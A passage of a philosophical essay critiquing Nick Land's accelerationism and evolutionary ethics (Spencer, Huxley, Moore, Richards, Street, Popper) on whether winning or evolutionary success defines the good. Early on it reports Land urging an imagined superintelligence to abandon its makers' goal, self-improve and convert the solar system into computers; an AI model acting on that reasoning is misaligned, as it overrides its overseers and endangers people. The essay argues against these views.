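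- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act on it.

The list is commendably specific, but the opposite findings would not all support Land. If a machine's goal drifted from paperclips to staples as it learned, that would show that goals are unstable, but not that they move towards intelligence. And if a singleton did lock in a narrow goal, the evidence would probably come too late to be useful.

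The contest between agents is the most direct test. A fair version would have to give copies of the same system equal computing power and different final goals, and run long enough for their concepts to change. Otherwise the winner might succeed because of a bigger computer or early luck. The contest should also include an agent that wants only to grow and uses intelligence when that helps it grow. If the agent that wants intelligence beat the one that wants paperclips but lost to the one that wants growth, a contest between only the first two would seem to support Land.

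## Whether outcompeting confers authority

Suppose someone ran this contest and the agent that wanted intelligence beat the other two. Land's prediction would be much more plausible. But he also thinks that people who would rather keep their own values than make way for a greater intelligence have no case. He has urged an imaginary superintelligence to drop the goal its makers gave it, improve its own mind and turn the solar system into computing machinery. If self-improving intelligence did win, would that give anyone a reason to welcome it, or leave the losers with no standing to object?

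### Land and the split in accelerationism

Nick Land taught philosophy at Warwick University and went to Shanghai around the end of the century. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, by one of his former doctoral students, places him among the neoreactionaries, a group of anti-democratic bloggers. He is also the best-known accelerationist. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push it further in the direction it was already going. Alex Williams explains in e-flux that they finally advised caution, whereas Land wanted unlimited acceleration and saw capitalism as the ultimate agent of history. Williams and the philosophers Reza Negarestani and Ray Brassier belong to a rival wing of accelerationism that shares Land's technological ambition but wants collective reasoning to direct it. O'Sullivan's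 *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* describes both Negarestani and Brassier as inspired by Land, so some of his sharpest critics started out fairly close to him.

### "Hell-Baked"

In "Hell-Baked", Land accepts the label "Social Darwinist", by which he means that Darwinian selection has no limits that matter to us. He concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", since eyes, brains and parental love exist only because nearly everything else died over an enormous stretch of time. He calls it an iron law that any gene, person, society or culture that escapes this culling decays. He also argues that because no part of us lies outside our evolutionary inheritance, we have no independent standpoint from which to condemn the process. On this view, it is inconsistent to love what selection has produced but want selection to stop.

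Even if selection produced things we value, that history alone would not justify continuing it. Surgeons learned a great deal about rebuilding faces by treating soldiers wounded in the First World War. Patients today benefit from what those surgeons learned, but they have no reason to want another war, because surgeons can keep the techniques without one. Land therefore needs the iron law, which implies that we can't keep what selection produced unless the culling continues.

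The law is partly true. Suppose that a dominant gene causes a disease, that carriers have 20% fewer children than other people, and that each normal copy of the gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mutating in each generation. New mutations and selection balance when about one person in 10,000 is a carrier. If doctors then find a treatment that lets carriers live and have children like anyone else, the share of carriers rises by about two in 100,000 each generation, so it doubles after five generations, or roughly 150 years. Two people in 10,000 then need the treatment, whereas before one in 10,000 had the disease and no treatment. Land would call this decay, but the carriers would probably call it progress, and they would be right by most standards other than the ability to survive without medicine.

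Cultures can also preserve things without killing anybody. Monks who copied a text could compare it with other copies and correct the mistakes. Land's own account of science also suggests that killing is unnecessary. He regards an experiment as a stand-in for the battlefield, because a theory that fails has to be abandoned even if everyone still agrees with it. But an experiment can rule out a theory without killing anyone. For example, engineers can learn which car designs kill drivers by crashing cars with dummies inside. Land could reply that we can trust such substitutes only if they are checked against the real thing. That is true of crash tests, and engineers check them by studying road accidents. The need for such checks is a good reason to keep records of accidents, but it doesn't justify causing more.

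### The pill that makes Gandhi cleverer

Land thinks that Arbital's story about Gandhi makes the choice too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill would do. Land instead imagines a pill that would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't predict the changes, because he would need the intelligence the pill would give him to think them through. Land thinks Gandhi's only options are to take the pill or refuse it. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing, and thinks that any answer except "no" is self-defeating.

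Schooling gives his question some force. A child can't foresee what she will care about after twenty years of education, and few educated adults wish they had stayed at home. One defender of Land imagines a line from a thermostat through a mosquito, a rat and a chimpanzee to a human being. Curiosity grows along the line, and those at each stage couldn't understand the values of the next. The defender thinks we are lucky that our early ancestors didn't hold back to protect what they valued. But the people who approve of this outcome are its heirs, and if rats had come to rule the Earth, intelligent rats would presumably approve of that outcome too.

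The pill may also differ from schooling by changing Gandhi's values without any reasoning on his part. He might become cleverer, study the arguments and give up a belief because he has found a mistake in it. But the pill might instead dull his compassion, as some brain injuries do, while sharpening his memory. His new values would then be a side effect. If he refuses the pill because he fears that side effect, he is not rating anything above intelligence as a guide.

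Gandhi also has more than two options. He could look for other ways of becoming more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values, as one critic of Land pointed out. He could also first try to work out the difference between subverting a value and improving it, take a quarter of a pill, or watch what happens to somebody else who takes one. A sympathiser of Land's answered that the pill only stands for thinking, which changes people's values in practice. It often does, though some people think hard about ethics and decide to keep the values they have. And if the pill is just thinking, Gandhi can take it a little at a time and stop to check the results, as people usually do when they think.

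Even if he has to decide at once, he can weigh the risk. Suppose that the pill would make him ten times as effective, but that there is a chance p that he would then work for things he now abhors. If he counts a unit of that harm as exactly as bad as a unit of his present work is good, refusing is worth 1 and taking the pill is worth

10(1 − p) − 10p

Gandhi should take the pill if p is below 45%. A pill that made him a thousand times as effective would raise the limit only to 49.95%, because it would multiply the harm as much as the good. Land would object that this calculation uses Gandhi's old values to judge his new ones. But his old values are the only ones he has when he chooses, and if he expects some of the changes to correct his mistakes, he can count those as good.

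### Thinking about whether to think

Land believes that anyone who considers these objections has already taken his side. His argument, which he calls the will-to-think, has four premises:

Premise 1: Anyone who asks whether some value ranks above thinking has to think about it.

Premise 2: She therefore relies on thinking to settle the question.

Premise 3: If she concludes that something ranks above thinking, she undermines the method that led her there.

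Premise 4: If she refuses to think about the question, she has no reason to offer for her answer.

Conclusion: Nobody can consistently defend a value that ranks above thinking.

Land goes on to infer that creating superior minds should be our overriding priority.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and they are a good answer to someone who argues that we should never trust arguments. The third is a mistake. A woman who uses a map to get home relies on it all the way, but she can care more about her home than about the map without contradicting herself. Reasoning can even lead people to stop reasoning, without losing faith in it. A chess player with ten seconds left should make a move, and a man who has given up drinking may decide, for excellent reasons, not to reconsider whether one glass would hurt.

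Relying on intelligence doesn't commit us to wanting as much of it as possible, just as relying on our eyes doesn't commit us to wanting as many eyes as possible. Land's better argument is that a superior mind would solve any problem better than we can. This is plausible for many problems if the mind is working for us, but a brilliant lawyer doesn't help us if the other side has hired her. There are also problems that no other mind can solve for us, however able it is. A father who has promised to read to his daughter has to do the reading himself, even if he could build a machine that reads better.

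Land admits that argument may not settle anything between people who will think and people who won't, and says the practical question is who will win. This fits poorly with the rest of his case. A mob that burned down an academy would not have refuted the theorems its members had proved, and someone who trusts thinking above everything else has particular reason to insist on that. If the argument for the will-to-think were sound, it would still be sound after the thinkers had lost. So the more seriously we take it, the less we can let the outcome of a contest overrule the conclusions we reach by thinking.

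### Whatever we want leads through Pythia

Land calls the superior mind Pythia, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. He argues that we really want Pythia, because whatever we consistently want leads through it.

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk observed that indirect methods of production can yield more than direct ones. A fisherman may eat better in the long run if he stops fishing for a week to make a net, and better still if he first makes tools for making nets. If nearly every ambitious goal requires a superior mind, the preparation could last much longer than the century the paperclip machine spent reinvesting everything. A machine built to give human beings a happy future and a machine built only to increase intelligence might both spend a million years building computers and collecting energy, and Land might reasonably ask what difference their goals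 make.

In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the text of a deliberately impolite talk, Negarestani attacks the inference from needing something to really wanting it. He points out that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is what he really wants. In his view, Land uses "want" first for a goal, then for a necessary step toward it, and finally for our true desire.

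The oxygen example also suggests that we can tell the two machines apart by asking what each would do if it no longer needed the detour. A fisherman who finds a year's supply of fish on his doorstep will probably leave the net unfinished, while a writer who could live without breathing would go on writing. We also need most means only up to a point. A writer needs enough oxygen, but breathing pure oxygen for several days will damage her lungs. Even if everything we want required more intelligence than we have now, it might not require as much intelligence as possible.

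We also don't need Pythia for everything we want. Someone can walk her dog this evening without it, and if she wants people to go on governing themselves, a mind with power over everyone may defeat her purpose. Land might reply that such wants aren't "consistent", because people who have them will lose to people who build Pythia, but this assumes what he needed to show, that only the wants of winners count.

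Suppose a town can reach its market only by a toll bridge. The townspeople all use the bridge, but they may want lower tolls, a second bridge or a market on their own side of the river, so their journeys don't show that they want the bridge to prosper. Negarestani thinks that people who have to go through Pythia should likewise demand the right to contest the route, bypass it or get rid of it.

Land dismisses complaints that means have replaced ends. The usual example, which Pollack gives in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, is that capitalism is supposed to relieve hunger and give people time for other things, so something has gone wrong if accumulating wealth becomes its purpose. According to Negarestani, Land holds that to deplore this reversal is to advocate stupidity. But a person who asks what her wealth is for is deciding how much to acquire and when to stop. That takes some intelligence,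 and she can do it without objecting to acquiring wealth efficiently.

### Results, prices and rules

Negarestani's main objection would stand even if Land were right about who wins. He argues that saying one thing outcompeted another reports the result of a selection process and justifies nothing, which is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" again. Nor does the result show that intelligence caused the victory, since a trait can be selected only because it accompanies the trait that led to success.

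Negarestani also discusses Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*. Its captain, Wolf Larsen, has educated himself and lectures his victims on the law of survival while he brutalises them. His brother, Death Larsen, can barely read, but defeats him through bribery and sabotage. Wolf ends up blind. Negarestani describes this as "the world ruining you without endorsing you". If winning conferred authority, Death would have it, though he has no philosophy and needs none to win. Land admires intelligence and expects it to win, so he may never have to choose between admiring intelligence and siding with the winner. But a reader who thinks more highly of Wolf than of Death is using some standard other than victory.

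Prices raise a similar problem, because Land relies on commercial selection to improve things even where nobody can say what the improvement is. Negarestani replies that a price is a signal, not a reason. It reflects what people know, what is scarce, and who has power over whom. Suppose that during a drought one household will pay £50 for a tank of water to fill its swimming pool, while another needs the water to drink but has only £20. The first household gets the water. If the second then inherits £40, it can outbid the first, although neither household's need has changed. Negarestani's claim is slightly too strong, since a rise in the price of coal does give a factory a reason to burn less of it. But that reason doesn't show that the arrangement that produced the price is a good one.

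People also make many of the environments in which selection happens. Negarestani takes this point from the Russian revolutionary Alexander Bogdanov, who treated selection as occurring in every kind of organisation. A boxing association that introduces weight classes will have different champions. Two railway companies that need to run trains on each other's lines will do better by agreeing on a gauge than by trying to ruin each other, because each is a large part of the other's environment. We could change the rules of such a contest next year and get a different winner, so it would be strange to treat the current winner as beyond criticism.

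Land can reply that the societies that write the rules also compete. A country that runs its contests badly may lose to one that runs them well, and nobody referees the competition between them. If so, there will always be some contest that nobody controls. But being beyond anyone's control doesn't give a contest authority, any more than it gives a storm authority over the crew of a ship it sinks.

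### Reasons that others can contest

Negarestani regards rationality as a practice in which people make claims, accept what follows from them and withdraw them when others find mistakes. He thinks Land has left this out. A scientist who claims that a drug works has to accept that patients who take it should recover more often than those who don't. If they don't recover more often, she has to revise the claim, however much she would like to keep it. People can also criticize and correct the standards that guide this practice.

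He grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped produce some of our mental abilities, including deception and quick guesses about where a moving animal will be next. But he denies that we can learn what good reasoning is from this ancestry. A predator succeeds by eating, whereas a proof succeeds if each step follows from the earlier ones, which other mathematicians can check. Someone who bullied every referee into accepting a faulty proof would win the dispute but still have no proof. Cheating doesn't reduce the rules to power either, because it requires rules to break.

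Negarestani doesn't use "contestable" to mean that the majority decides. He agrees with Land that majorities can be stupid and that powerful groups can capture institutions. A lone mathematician who finds an error has a good objection even if everyone else votes against her, because what matters is whether the error is real. This makes it harder to defend the view that winning confers authority, since she still has standing to object after losing the vote.

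Negarestani goes too far when he says that intelligence we can't make intelligible isn't intelligence at all. A machine might discover things by methods no human could follow, and it would be odd to call it unintelligent for that reason. His view is more defensible as a claim about authority, that a machine's intelligence doesn't by itself oblige anyone to accept its decisions if nobody can examine or correct them.

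### Le's test by results

Vincent Le defended Land against Negarestani in a 2019 essay, "Spirit in the Crypt". According to Negarestani, a hostile reader, Le accuses the rationalist wing of dogmatic humanism for insisting that thinking must meet standards that depend on human language and society, and so deciding in advance what every possible intelligence must be like. In this summary, Le would let results decide, because he thinks superior intelligences will expose our illusions better than we could by exchanging reasons, and only time will tell which of our ideas survive.

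Chess programs have shown, through won games rather than arguments, that some principles masters used to teach are unreliable. If the masters had refused to take a program seriously until its moves could be justified in their own terms, they would have learned much less.

The example works because everyone agreed beforehand that checkmate wins the game. Outside games, somebody has to decide which results matter. If the test is which intelligence grows or survives, Le has only repeated that the winner wins. If the test is which one cures diseases or makes accurate predictions, winning may be excellent evidence that an intelligence is good at these things, but then we are judging it by a standard other than winning. Letting the competition run longer doesn't give us a standard, and we still have to choose when to stop. In the earlier example of the two programs, A was ahead for two hundred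 rounds and B after that, so the winner depends on when we stop.

Negarestani also says that "only time will tell" defeats itself, because anyone who offers it as a reason is still giving reasons, but this is less convincing. Two friends can argue for settling a dispute with a coin, toss it and stop arguing. However, they could reasonably object if they found that the coin had two heads, and Land's side seems unwilling to allow any such objection to time or the market.

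The charge of humanism has more force. Negarestani answers that participants in the practice of giving reasons need not be human. Anything that can bind itself by norms can join, and people would then owe it recognition and have no right to use it as a tool. The existing members still have to decide whether a newcomer meets this condition, and they may judge as badly as Aristotle judged slaves. But those wrongly excluded can object that they do reason, and offer evidence of it. If winning decided who belonged, they would have no grounds for complaint while they were losing.

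Even if Le is right about humanism, Land's arguments about Pythia and the will-to-think would still fail. The oxygen and map examples show that his conclusions don't follow from his premises, and they don't depend on any theory about language or society. A superior intelligence that reasoned well would presumably notice this too.

### Can the products of selection judge it?

"Hell-Baked" claims that if selection shaped our brains and customs, it also shaped the norms we use to condemn it, so perhaps our objections are only one more adaptation. Land often explains objections this way, as signs of fear or as friction created by the process itself. Negarestani rightly protests that if every objection is a symptom, nobody ever has to answer one, although he does something similar when he describes Land's readers as people looking for permission to do what they already wanted. Explaining why someone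 objects does not show that the objection is wrong, just as a hypochondriac who sees a doctor only out of anxiety may still have a tumour.

We can use a product to judge the process that made it. A ruler can show that the doors of the factory that made it are too narrow, provided the ruler is accurate. Its origin matters if it gives us reason to doubt that accuracy. Selection probably made us fairly good at counting, since an ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave was safer knowing that one was still inside. We can be less sure about moral feelings, because a strong preference for one's own children would spread whether or not their lives mattered more than other children's.

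This is a serious worry about ethics, but it doesn't help Land. Selection also gave us whatever admiration we feel for strength and intelligence, so the same doubt applies to that admiration. Someone who distrusts every evolved value can't rely on one to argue that the winner should rule.

Pollack reaches a similar position by a different argument. If there are purposes beyond nature, he argues, then Land can't know that looking for them is hopeless. If there are none, we are free to choose our goals, and Pollack might choose the health, harmony and happiness of human societies. The second argument is slightly hasty, since some choices might be foolish even in a universe without purposes. But Land would still have to explain why the absence of any purpose beyond nature should oblige us to adopt the goal he prefers.

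We can also use some inherited norms to correct others. Opponents of slavery inherited norms that permitted it, but they also inherited ideas about cruelty and fairness, which they used to argue against it. This is the kind of revision Negarestani has in mind. Even so, two societies could revise their norms with great care and still end up with very different ones, and a machine's norms might differ even more.

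Some of Land's sympathisers conclude that human values are parochial because they wouldn't convince a very different mind, whereas almost any mind has a use for intelligence. But a mother who wants her son to live doesn't expect a spider to agree, and the spider's indifference gives her no reason to change her mind. Many minds would also reject the very demand that values appeal to every possible mind. Almost every mind has a use for intelligence, much as nearly everyone wants money, but few people think we should value money above everything else.

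lumpenspace has a better argument, which doesn't depend on winning at all. A universe full of paperclips would be worthless, on this view, while the growth of intelligence and complexity is the only process we know of that can create new value. That would be a good reason to care about intelligence. But if it matters because of what it creates, then an intelligence that defeated every rival and went on to create nothing worth having would be a failure by lumpenspace's own standard, and the losers would be entitled to object.

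## Whether the direction of evolution or growth can define the good

lumpenspace's argument about creating value judges a winner by what it creates, so it needs a standard besides winning. Some writers have hoped to do without one. They think that the direction in which life evolves, or in which a civilisation grows, already tells us what is good. The best-known Victorian version comes from the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, and a recent one comes from a group of technologists who appeal to thermodynamics.

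### Spencer on more evolved conduct

Spencer's *The Data of Ethics* (1879) starts with animals. It defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and counts conduct as more evolved when the adjustments are more numerous and effective. A microscopic infusorian swims about at random and lives only until it fails to bump into food or is swallowed. A rotifer, which is a little more complex, sucks in food with its whirling hairs and anchors itself by its tail. A cod has to lay a million eggs for two young to reach breeding age, whereas an elephant can detect food from far away, fight off attackers and brush away flies with a branch.

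Spencer measures life by multiplying its length by its "breadth", meaning how much activity it contains in a given time. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish but does much less in any given hour. If an oyster lived for ten years at one unit of activity a year, and a cuttlefish for two years at eight units a year, the cuttlefish would have had more life, by 16 units to 10.

Conduct also includes raising young and dealing with others. A hawk can feed its brood only by killing small birds, so it succeeds only if they fail. Spencer infers that the most evolved conduct would let everyone achieve their ends without preventing others from doing so. He thinks this is possible only in permanently peaceful societies, and that conduct would be higher still if people also helped one another. This is far from a defence of conquest, although he also uses his measure to rank what he calls higher and lower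 races.

He then tries to show that conduct of this kind is what we call good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: More evolved conduct produces more life for the agent, the agent's children and other people.

Premise 2: Life brings more pleasure than pain.

Premise 3: Conduct is good if its total effects are pleasurable and bad if they are painful.

Conclusion: More evolved conduct is better.

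Spencer admits that he needs the second premise. If life were mostly misery, he says, we should blame people for prolonging it. He thinks that optimists and pessimists both accept the third premise, because they disagree only about whether life brings more pleasure or pain. He supports it by imagining familiar acts with the opposite effects. He argues that we wouldn't count theft as a crime if having his pocket picked filled a man with joy and improved his prospects, and we wouldn't praise nurses if nursing the sick always made their pain worse.

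Later in the book he argues that pleasure and survival should go together, because animals repeat what they enjoy and avoid what hurts, so a species that enjoyed harmful things would die out. This may explain why eating is pleasant and burns are painful, but it doesn't show that pleasure outweighs pain over a whole life, since pain can keep an animal alive too. In Spencer's own example, only two of a cod's million eggs produce adults. Nobody knows whether very young fish feel anything, but if they do, the example casts doubt on his second premise.

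### Huxley's lichens

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, argues against defining the good by the direction of evolution in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepts that our moral feelings evolved, but says that our immoral feelings did too, so the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He expects that we will one day understand how our sense of beauty evolved, and that this won't make anything more or less beautiful.

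Huxley blames part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". If our hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, and hardly anyone would call their survival a moral improvement.

Huxley also claims, more boldly, that goodness requires self-restraint and helping others, the opposite of what brings success in the struggle for existence, so a society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process". He aims this partly at individualists who doubted whether a community may force its members to contribute to its upkeep. Spencer, who wanted a very small state, was an obvious target. He and Spencer recommend much the same conduct in private life, since both want people to live in peace and help each other, but Huxley doesn't think people can learn this from evolution.

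The American philosopher John Dewey replied in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought Huxley's own words showed that Huxley didn't mean the opposition to be absolute. Huxley had compared society to a garden, where a gardener protects plants that weeds would otherwise choke. Dewey answered that gardeners are part of nature too, and that fitness depends on the surroundings. People live mostly among other people, so someone whom nobody trusts may be unfit in the biological sense.

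Dewey is right that Huxley exaggerated the conflict between natural selection and ethics. A mother who feeds her baby does what selection favours, and she doesn't have to resist it to do right. But if fitness depends on the society, being fit is only as good as the society is. Where the secret police pay well for information, informers are fit. Huxley could judge such a society by whether it made as many people as possible fit to survive, which was his own aim.

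### The step Moore found missing

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argues that Spencer's first two chapters show at most that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others. Spencer then concludes that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore finds nothing in those chapters to show that being more evolved makes conduct better, and Spencer doesn't seem to notice that his argument needs this. Moore suspects him of the "naturalistic fallacy", Moore's name for treating "good" as if it meant some natural property, such as "pleasant" or "more evolved".

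Moore admits that Spencer takes a different view elsewhere. Spencer's argument from pleasure makes evolution only a sign of goodness, so he moves between the definition reading and the evidence reading. Moore also finds a problem in the argument from pleasure. Suppose an island could support either 1,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, each with one more unit of pleasure than pain, or 100 people with a surplus of 20 units each. The larger population has more life, but the smaller one has twice as much net pleasure, 2,000 units to 1,000. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, the smaller population is better, even though life is pleasant on the whole in both. Spencer could reply that more life is good for its own sake, but then he would be giving up pleasure as the final test.

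Moore also observes that Europeans supposed they were a higher race because they tended to survive peoples such as the North American Indians, and he comments, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." Darwin's theory explains how one group comes to replace another. It would explain equally well how a species we think far lower than ourselves might outlive us on a colder Earth.

Moore also does not think that evolution has a permanent direction. Natural selection is a law about what happens under given conditions. The rise of complex animals is a historical event, and under other conditions the same law could produce simpler animals or human extinction. For example, fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes, and they have evolved just as much as fish that kept theirs.

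Moore does not object to the claim that evolution has in fact been progress, or that the more evolved is usually better. But anyone who defends either claim must already know what is good, and so probably doesn't need to learn it from evolution. Moore also accepts that we can learn from biology what is possible and how to achieve it, but medicine and engineering are useful to ethics in the same way.

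### The open question

Moore had a more general argument against defining "good", now known as the open-question argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains it by comparing two questions. If you ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, anyone who understands the words knows the answer. If you ask whether something pleasant is good, a person can understand the question and still be unsure. Moore concludes that "good" can't mean "pleasant". The same test seems to rule out defining "good" as "evolutionarily successful", since someone who knows that a species has outlasted all its rivals can still sensibly ask whether that is good.

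The test has limits. Water is H2O, but chemists had to discover this because it isn't part of what the word "water" means. Before they did, people could understand the word and still doubt that water was H2O. Goodness might likewise be identical to some natural property, even though the question remains open to anyone who merely understands the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for this reason, most specialists think Moore's argument has no force against naturalism in general unless someone can repair it.

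Some philosophers doubt that Moore's open question argument even refutes definitions. William Frankena objected in 1939 that it begs the question, because a person who sincerely defines "good" as "pleasant" will regard the question of whether pleasant things are good as closed. A correct definition may also be far from obvious, so the question can seem open even when the definition is right. And Moore tried only a few definitions, which doesn't show that every other one would fail.

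McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, notes that the most influential recent defences of the argument concern the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. Calling an act good normally bears on whether to do it. By contrast, a farmer may know that a weed will outlast every other plant in his field and still have to decide whether to pull it up.

Someone who equates goodness with evolutionary success could accept that "good" and "successful" differ in meaning but claim that they name the same property, as "water" and "H2O" name the same substance. We can't refute this claim by asking what the words mean. But it should still fit the clearest cases of good and bad things, just as chemists would have dropped their claim about water if the stuff in lakes and rivers had turned out to contain no hydrogen.

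### Parasites and conquerors

The parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria is very successful, and it kills several hundred thousand people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If goodness is success, it is good that the parasite flourishes, and a mother who puts up a mosquito net is working against something good.

Smallpox is an even clearer case because vaccination eventually eradicated it. The virus killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization announced its eradication in 1980. Smallpox was bad because of what it did to the people who caught it, and an outbreak in 1900 was just as bad for them even though the virus would keep spreading for decades. If the direction of growth defined the good, smallpox would have been good while it was spreading and ceased to be good when people learned how to stop it.

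Suppose a nation exterminates its neighbours, settles their land and multiplies tenfold over two centuries. It has succeeded by almost any biological measure, so if growth defined the good, the extermination would be good. It would be bad only if the neighbours had fought off the attack. This standard is wrong, since most of us would think the plan terrible before anyone knew who would win, and worse if it worked.

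Some very good acts also fail by this standard. A nurse stays in a plague town, saves forty strangers and dies childless. A defender of the standard could count the success of the whole species instead, since forty survivors are good for humanity. But malaria is good for the parasite's species, so we need a reason to count our species and not the parasite's. "Because people matter more" is a sensible reason, but it isn't about evolutionary success. Counting over a very long period doesn't help much either, because well over 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct.

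A defender of the definition could accept all these results and say that we should change our moral opinions. Biologists did correct the common opinion that whales are fish, but they had evidence about whales' lungs, blood and ancestry, and nobody has comparable evidence that exterminations are good. If the defender is only proposing a new use of the word "good", we can accept it, but calling the exterminators "good" in that sense would not settle whether to stop them.

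### Julian Huxley on progress

The biologist Julian Huxley took a more hopeful view in 1943, when he lectured in the same Oxford series as his grandfather had fifty years earlier. He distinguished progress from specialisation, in which an animal becomes well suited to one way of life and may lose what it no longer needs, as the tapeworm has lost its gut. Progress, for him, meant gaining more control over the surroundings and more independence from them, in ways that left room for further gains. He counted warm blood as progress, along with our ability to hand on knowledge. He didn't identify goodness with survival. He thought that only human beings could now carry progress further, and that it was therefore right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, to respect individuals and help them develop, and to build a society that serves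 these aims.

Julian Huxley's view is much more attractive than a rule of following the winners, and it lets us condemn both the malaria parasite and the exterminators. But it does this because he added respect for individuals and for the things people value for their own sake. He didn't get these from the general direction of evolution, since bacteria still far outnumber mammals and many lineages have become parasites. He picked out the line that led to abilities we prize, which supports Moore's remark that calling evolution progress is already an ethical judgement.

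Without the additions, his standard would give us little guidance, since a tyrant with an excellent army and a national network of cameras has a great deal of control over his surroundings. *Evolution to Autonomy* repeats an old complaint that the general direction of human evolution, even if we could make it out, would be too vague to be useful. If a town had to choose between damming a valley for electricity and keeping it for farms and walkers, each side could truthfully say that its plan would open up new possibilities.

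### Richards and the drowning child

The historian of science Robert Richards offered a more ingenious defence in *Justification Through Biological Faith*, a 1986 reply to critics of an article he had published earlier that year. He asks them to grant that selection among relatives and among groups gave human beings a concern for the welfare of their community. He then tries to show that this history, if true, can justify moral judgements without any fallacy.

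Richards's main idea is that reasoning needs rules as well as premises. If we know that the streets are wet whenever it rains, and that it is raining, we infer that the streets are wet. The rule that lets us infer this isn't another premise. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that if we had to add each rule as a premise, we would need another rule to use it, and so on without end. Richards suggests that we have also evolved practical rules, such as the rule that takes us from "this act enhances the community good" to "I ought to do it". A woman who sees a child drowning can then validly conclude that she ought to try to save it. She has derived an "ought" from facts, which seems to close Hume's gap.

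To justify the rule, Richards argues that we can defend moral rules the way philosophers defend logic, by showing that they approve the judgments we are already confident about. He also argues that if a thing is fundamentally of some kind, it ought to act accordingly, and that human beings have evolved to be fundamentally moral. In his main article he compared this "ought" to the one in "thunder ought to follow lightning". But that seems to be a different sense of the word, one that tells us what to expect. If the woman walked away from the pond, we could say only that she had surprised us.

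The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that evolution gave us murderous impulses too. Richards replied that altruism and murder come from different selection pressures, so he can explain each of them separately. This explains both impulses but doesn't solve the problem of justifying one and not the other. Suppose we had also evolved a rule that took us from "this act weakens a rival tribe" to "I ought to do it". Such a rule is quite likely to spread if groups compete, and Richards relies partly on selection among groups. Inferences that followed the rule would be as valid as the woman's. We could reject it because it leads to terrible conclusions, but then we would be judging it by those conclusions, and whether it had evolved would no longer matter. It would also be hard to show from biology that kindness is more "fundamental" to us than hostility to strangers.

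Richards accepts the uncomfortable result that an Inca priest who sacrificed a young woman each year could be acting morally, because he cared about his community and meant to help it. This may be a fair judgement of the priest's character. But Richards also says that evolution supplies only the concern for the community, while culture and reasoning settle who belongs to it and what would help it. The soldiers of our exterminating nation might then count as moral by his standard, if their culture had taught them that their victims didn't belong. Richards could make a good case that they were mistaken about this, but it would rest on facts about the victims, not on how the soldiers' feelings evolved.

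### Street's dilemma

If selection shaped our moral feelings but doesn't justify them, perhaps we should trust them less. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse, 2009) opens with an earlier remark by Ruse and Edward O. Wilson that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection" to make people cooperate. The philosopher Sharon Street developed this worry more carefully in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism, the view that some truths about value don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels.

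Street starts from the claim that selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. Nearly everyone thinks, for instance, that they have a reason to do what would help their child survive. Creatures that had evolved differently would have had different convictions. Darwin thought that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

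A realist has to say whether these selective pressures had anything to do with the independent truths about value. If they didn't, our convictions could be mostly true only by a remarkable coincidence, as if we set out for Bermuda, let the wind and tides steer the boat, and happened to arrive. The realist could instead say that selection led us towards the truth, because ancestors who recognised it did better. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a better one is that these convictions spread because they led our ancestors to act in ways that left more descendants. Like the preference for one's own children, they would have spread whether or not they were true.

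Spencer had drawn a very different lesson from similar biology. His account of evolved conduct matched "the leading moral ideas" people had reached in other ways, and he took the match as confirmation. Street would expect them to match even if the ideas were false, because selection shaped both the conduct and the ideas. The match is therefore very weak evidence that the ideas are true.

Moore's objections don't help against Street. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists can now make their challenge without defining any key ethical concept or inferring what we ought to do from the course of evolution. Street accepts that things can be valuable, but she thinks value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, so there is no independent truth that selection could have led us to miss.

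Some naturalists think they can escape Street's dilemma. David Copp holds that to be good is to promote social cooperation. If so, and if selection led us to approve of whatever helps people cooperate, then we approve of these things because they are good. This is a good reply for anyone who already accepts Copp's account, but Street can ask how we know the account is right if we tested it against moral convictions that selection gave us.

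Selection is connected with success, but that doesn't let the claim that "good is evolutionary success" escape in the same way. Selection favours beliefs that help their holders succeed, and these needn't be true beliefs about what success is. Most of us believe that exterminating a people is terrible even when it brings evolutionary success. If goodness were evolutionary success, selection would have left most of us badly wrong about goodness, and anyone who accepted the identity would have to explain how they had avoided the mistake.

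### Whatever will prevail

Some people judge what is good by where history is going. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper called this "moral futurism" as part of his criticism of Marx. On this view, whatever will prevail is right, so we can decide which side to take by predicting which will win. Popper saw little difference between this and the doctrine that might is right, except that moral futurism defers to future power instead of present power.

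His main objection is that we can't decide what to do from a prediction alone. Suppose a historian could prove that slavery would return to some country in ten years. One citizen might invest in slave ships, while another might spend her life delaying slavery's return. If she delayed it by ten years, and 100,000 people would otherwise have been enslaved throughout that time, she would have prevented a million years of slavery. Neither citizen has made a mistake about the future. Siding with the slave owners because they will win is a moral choice that needs a moral defence.

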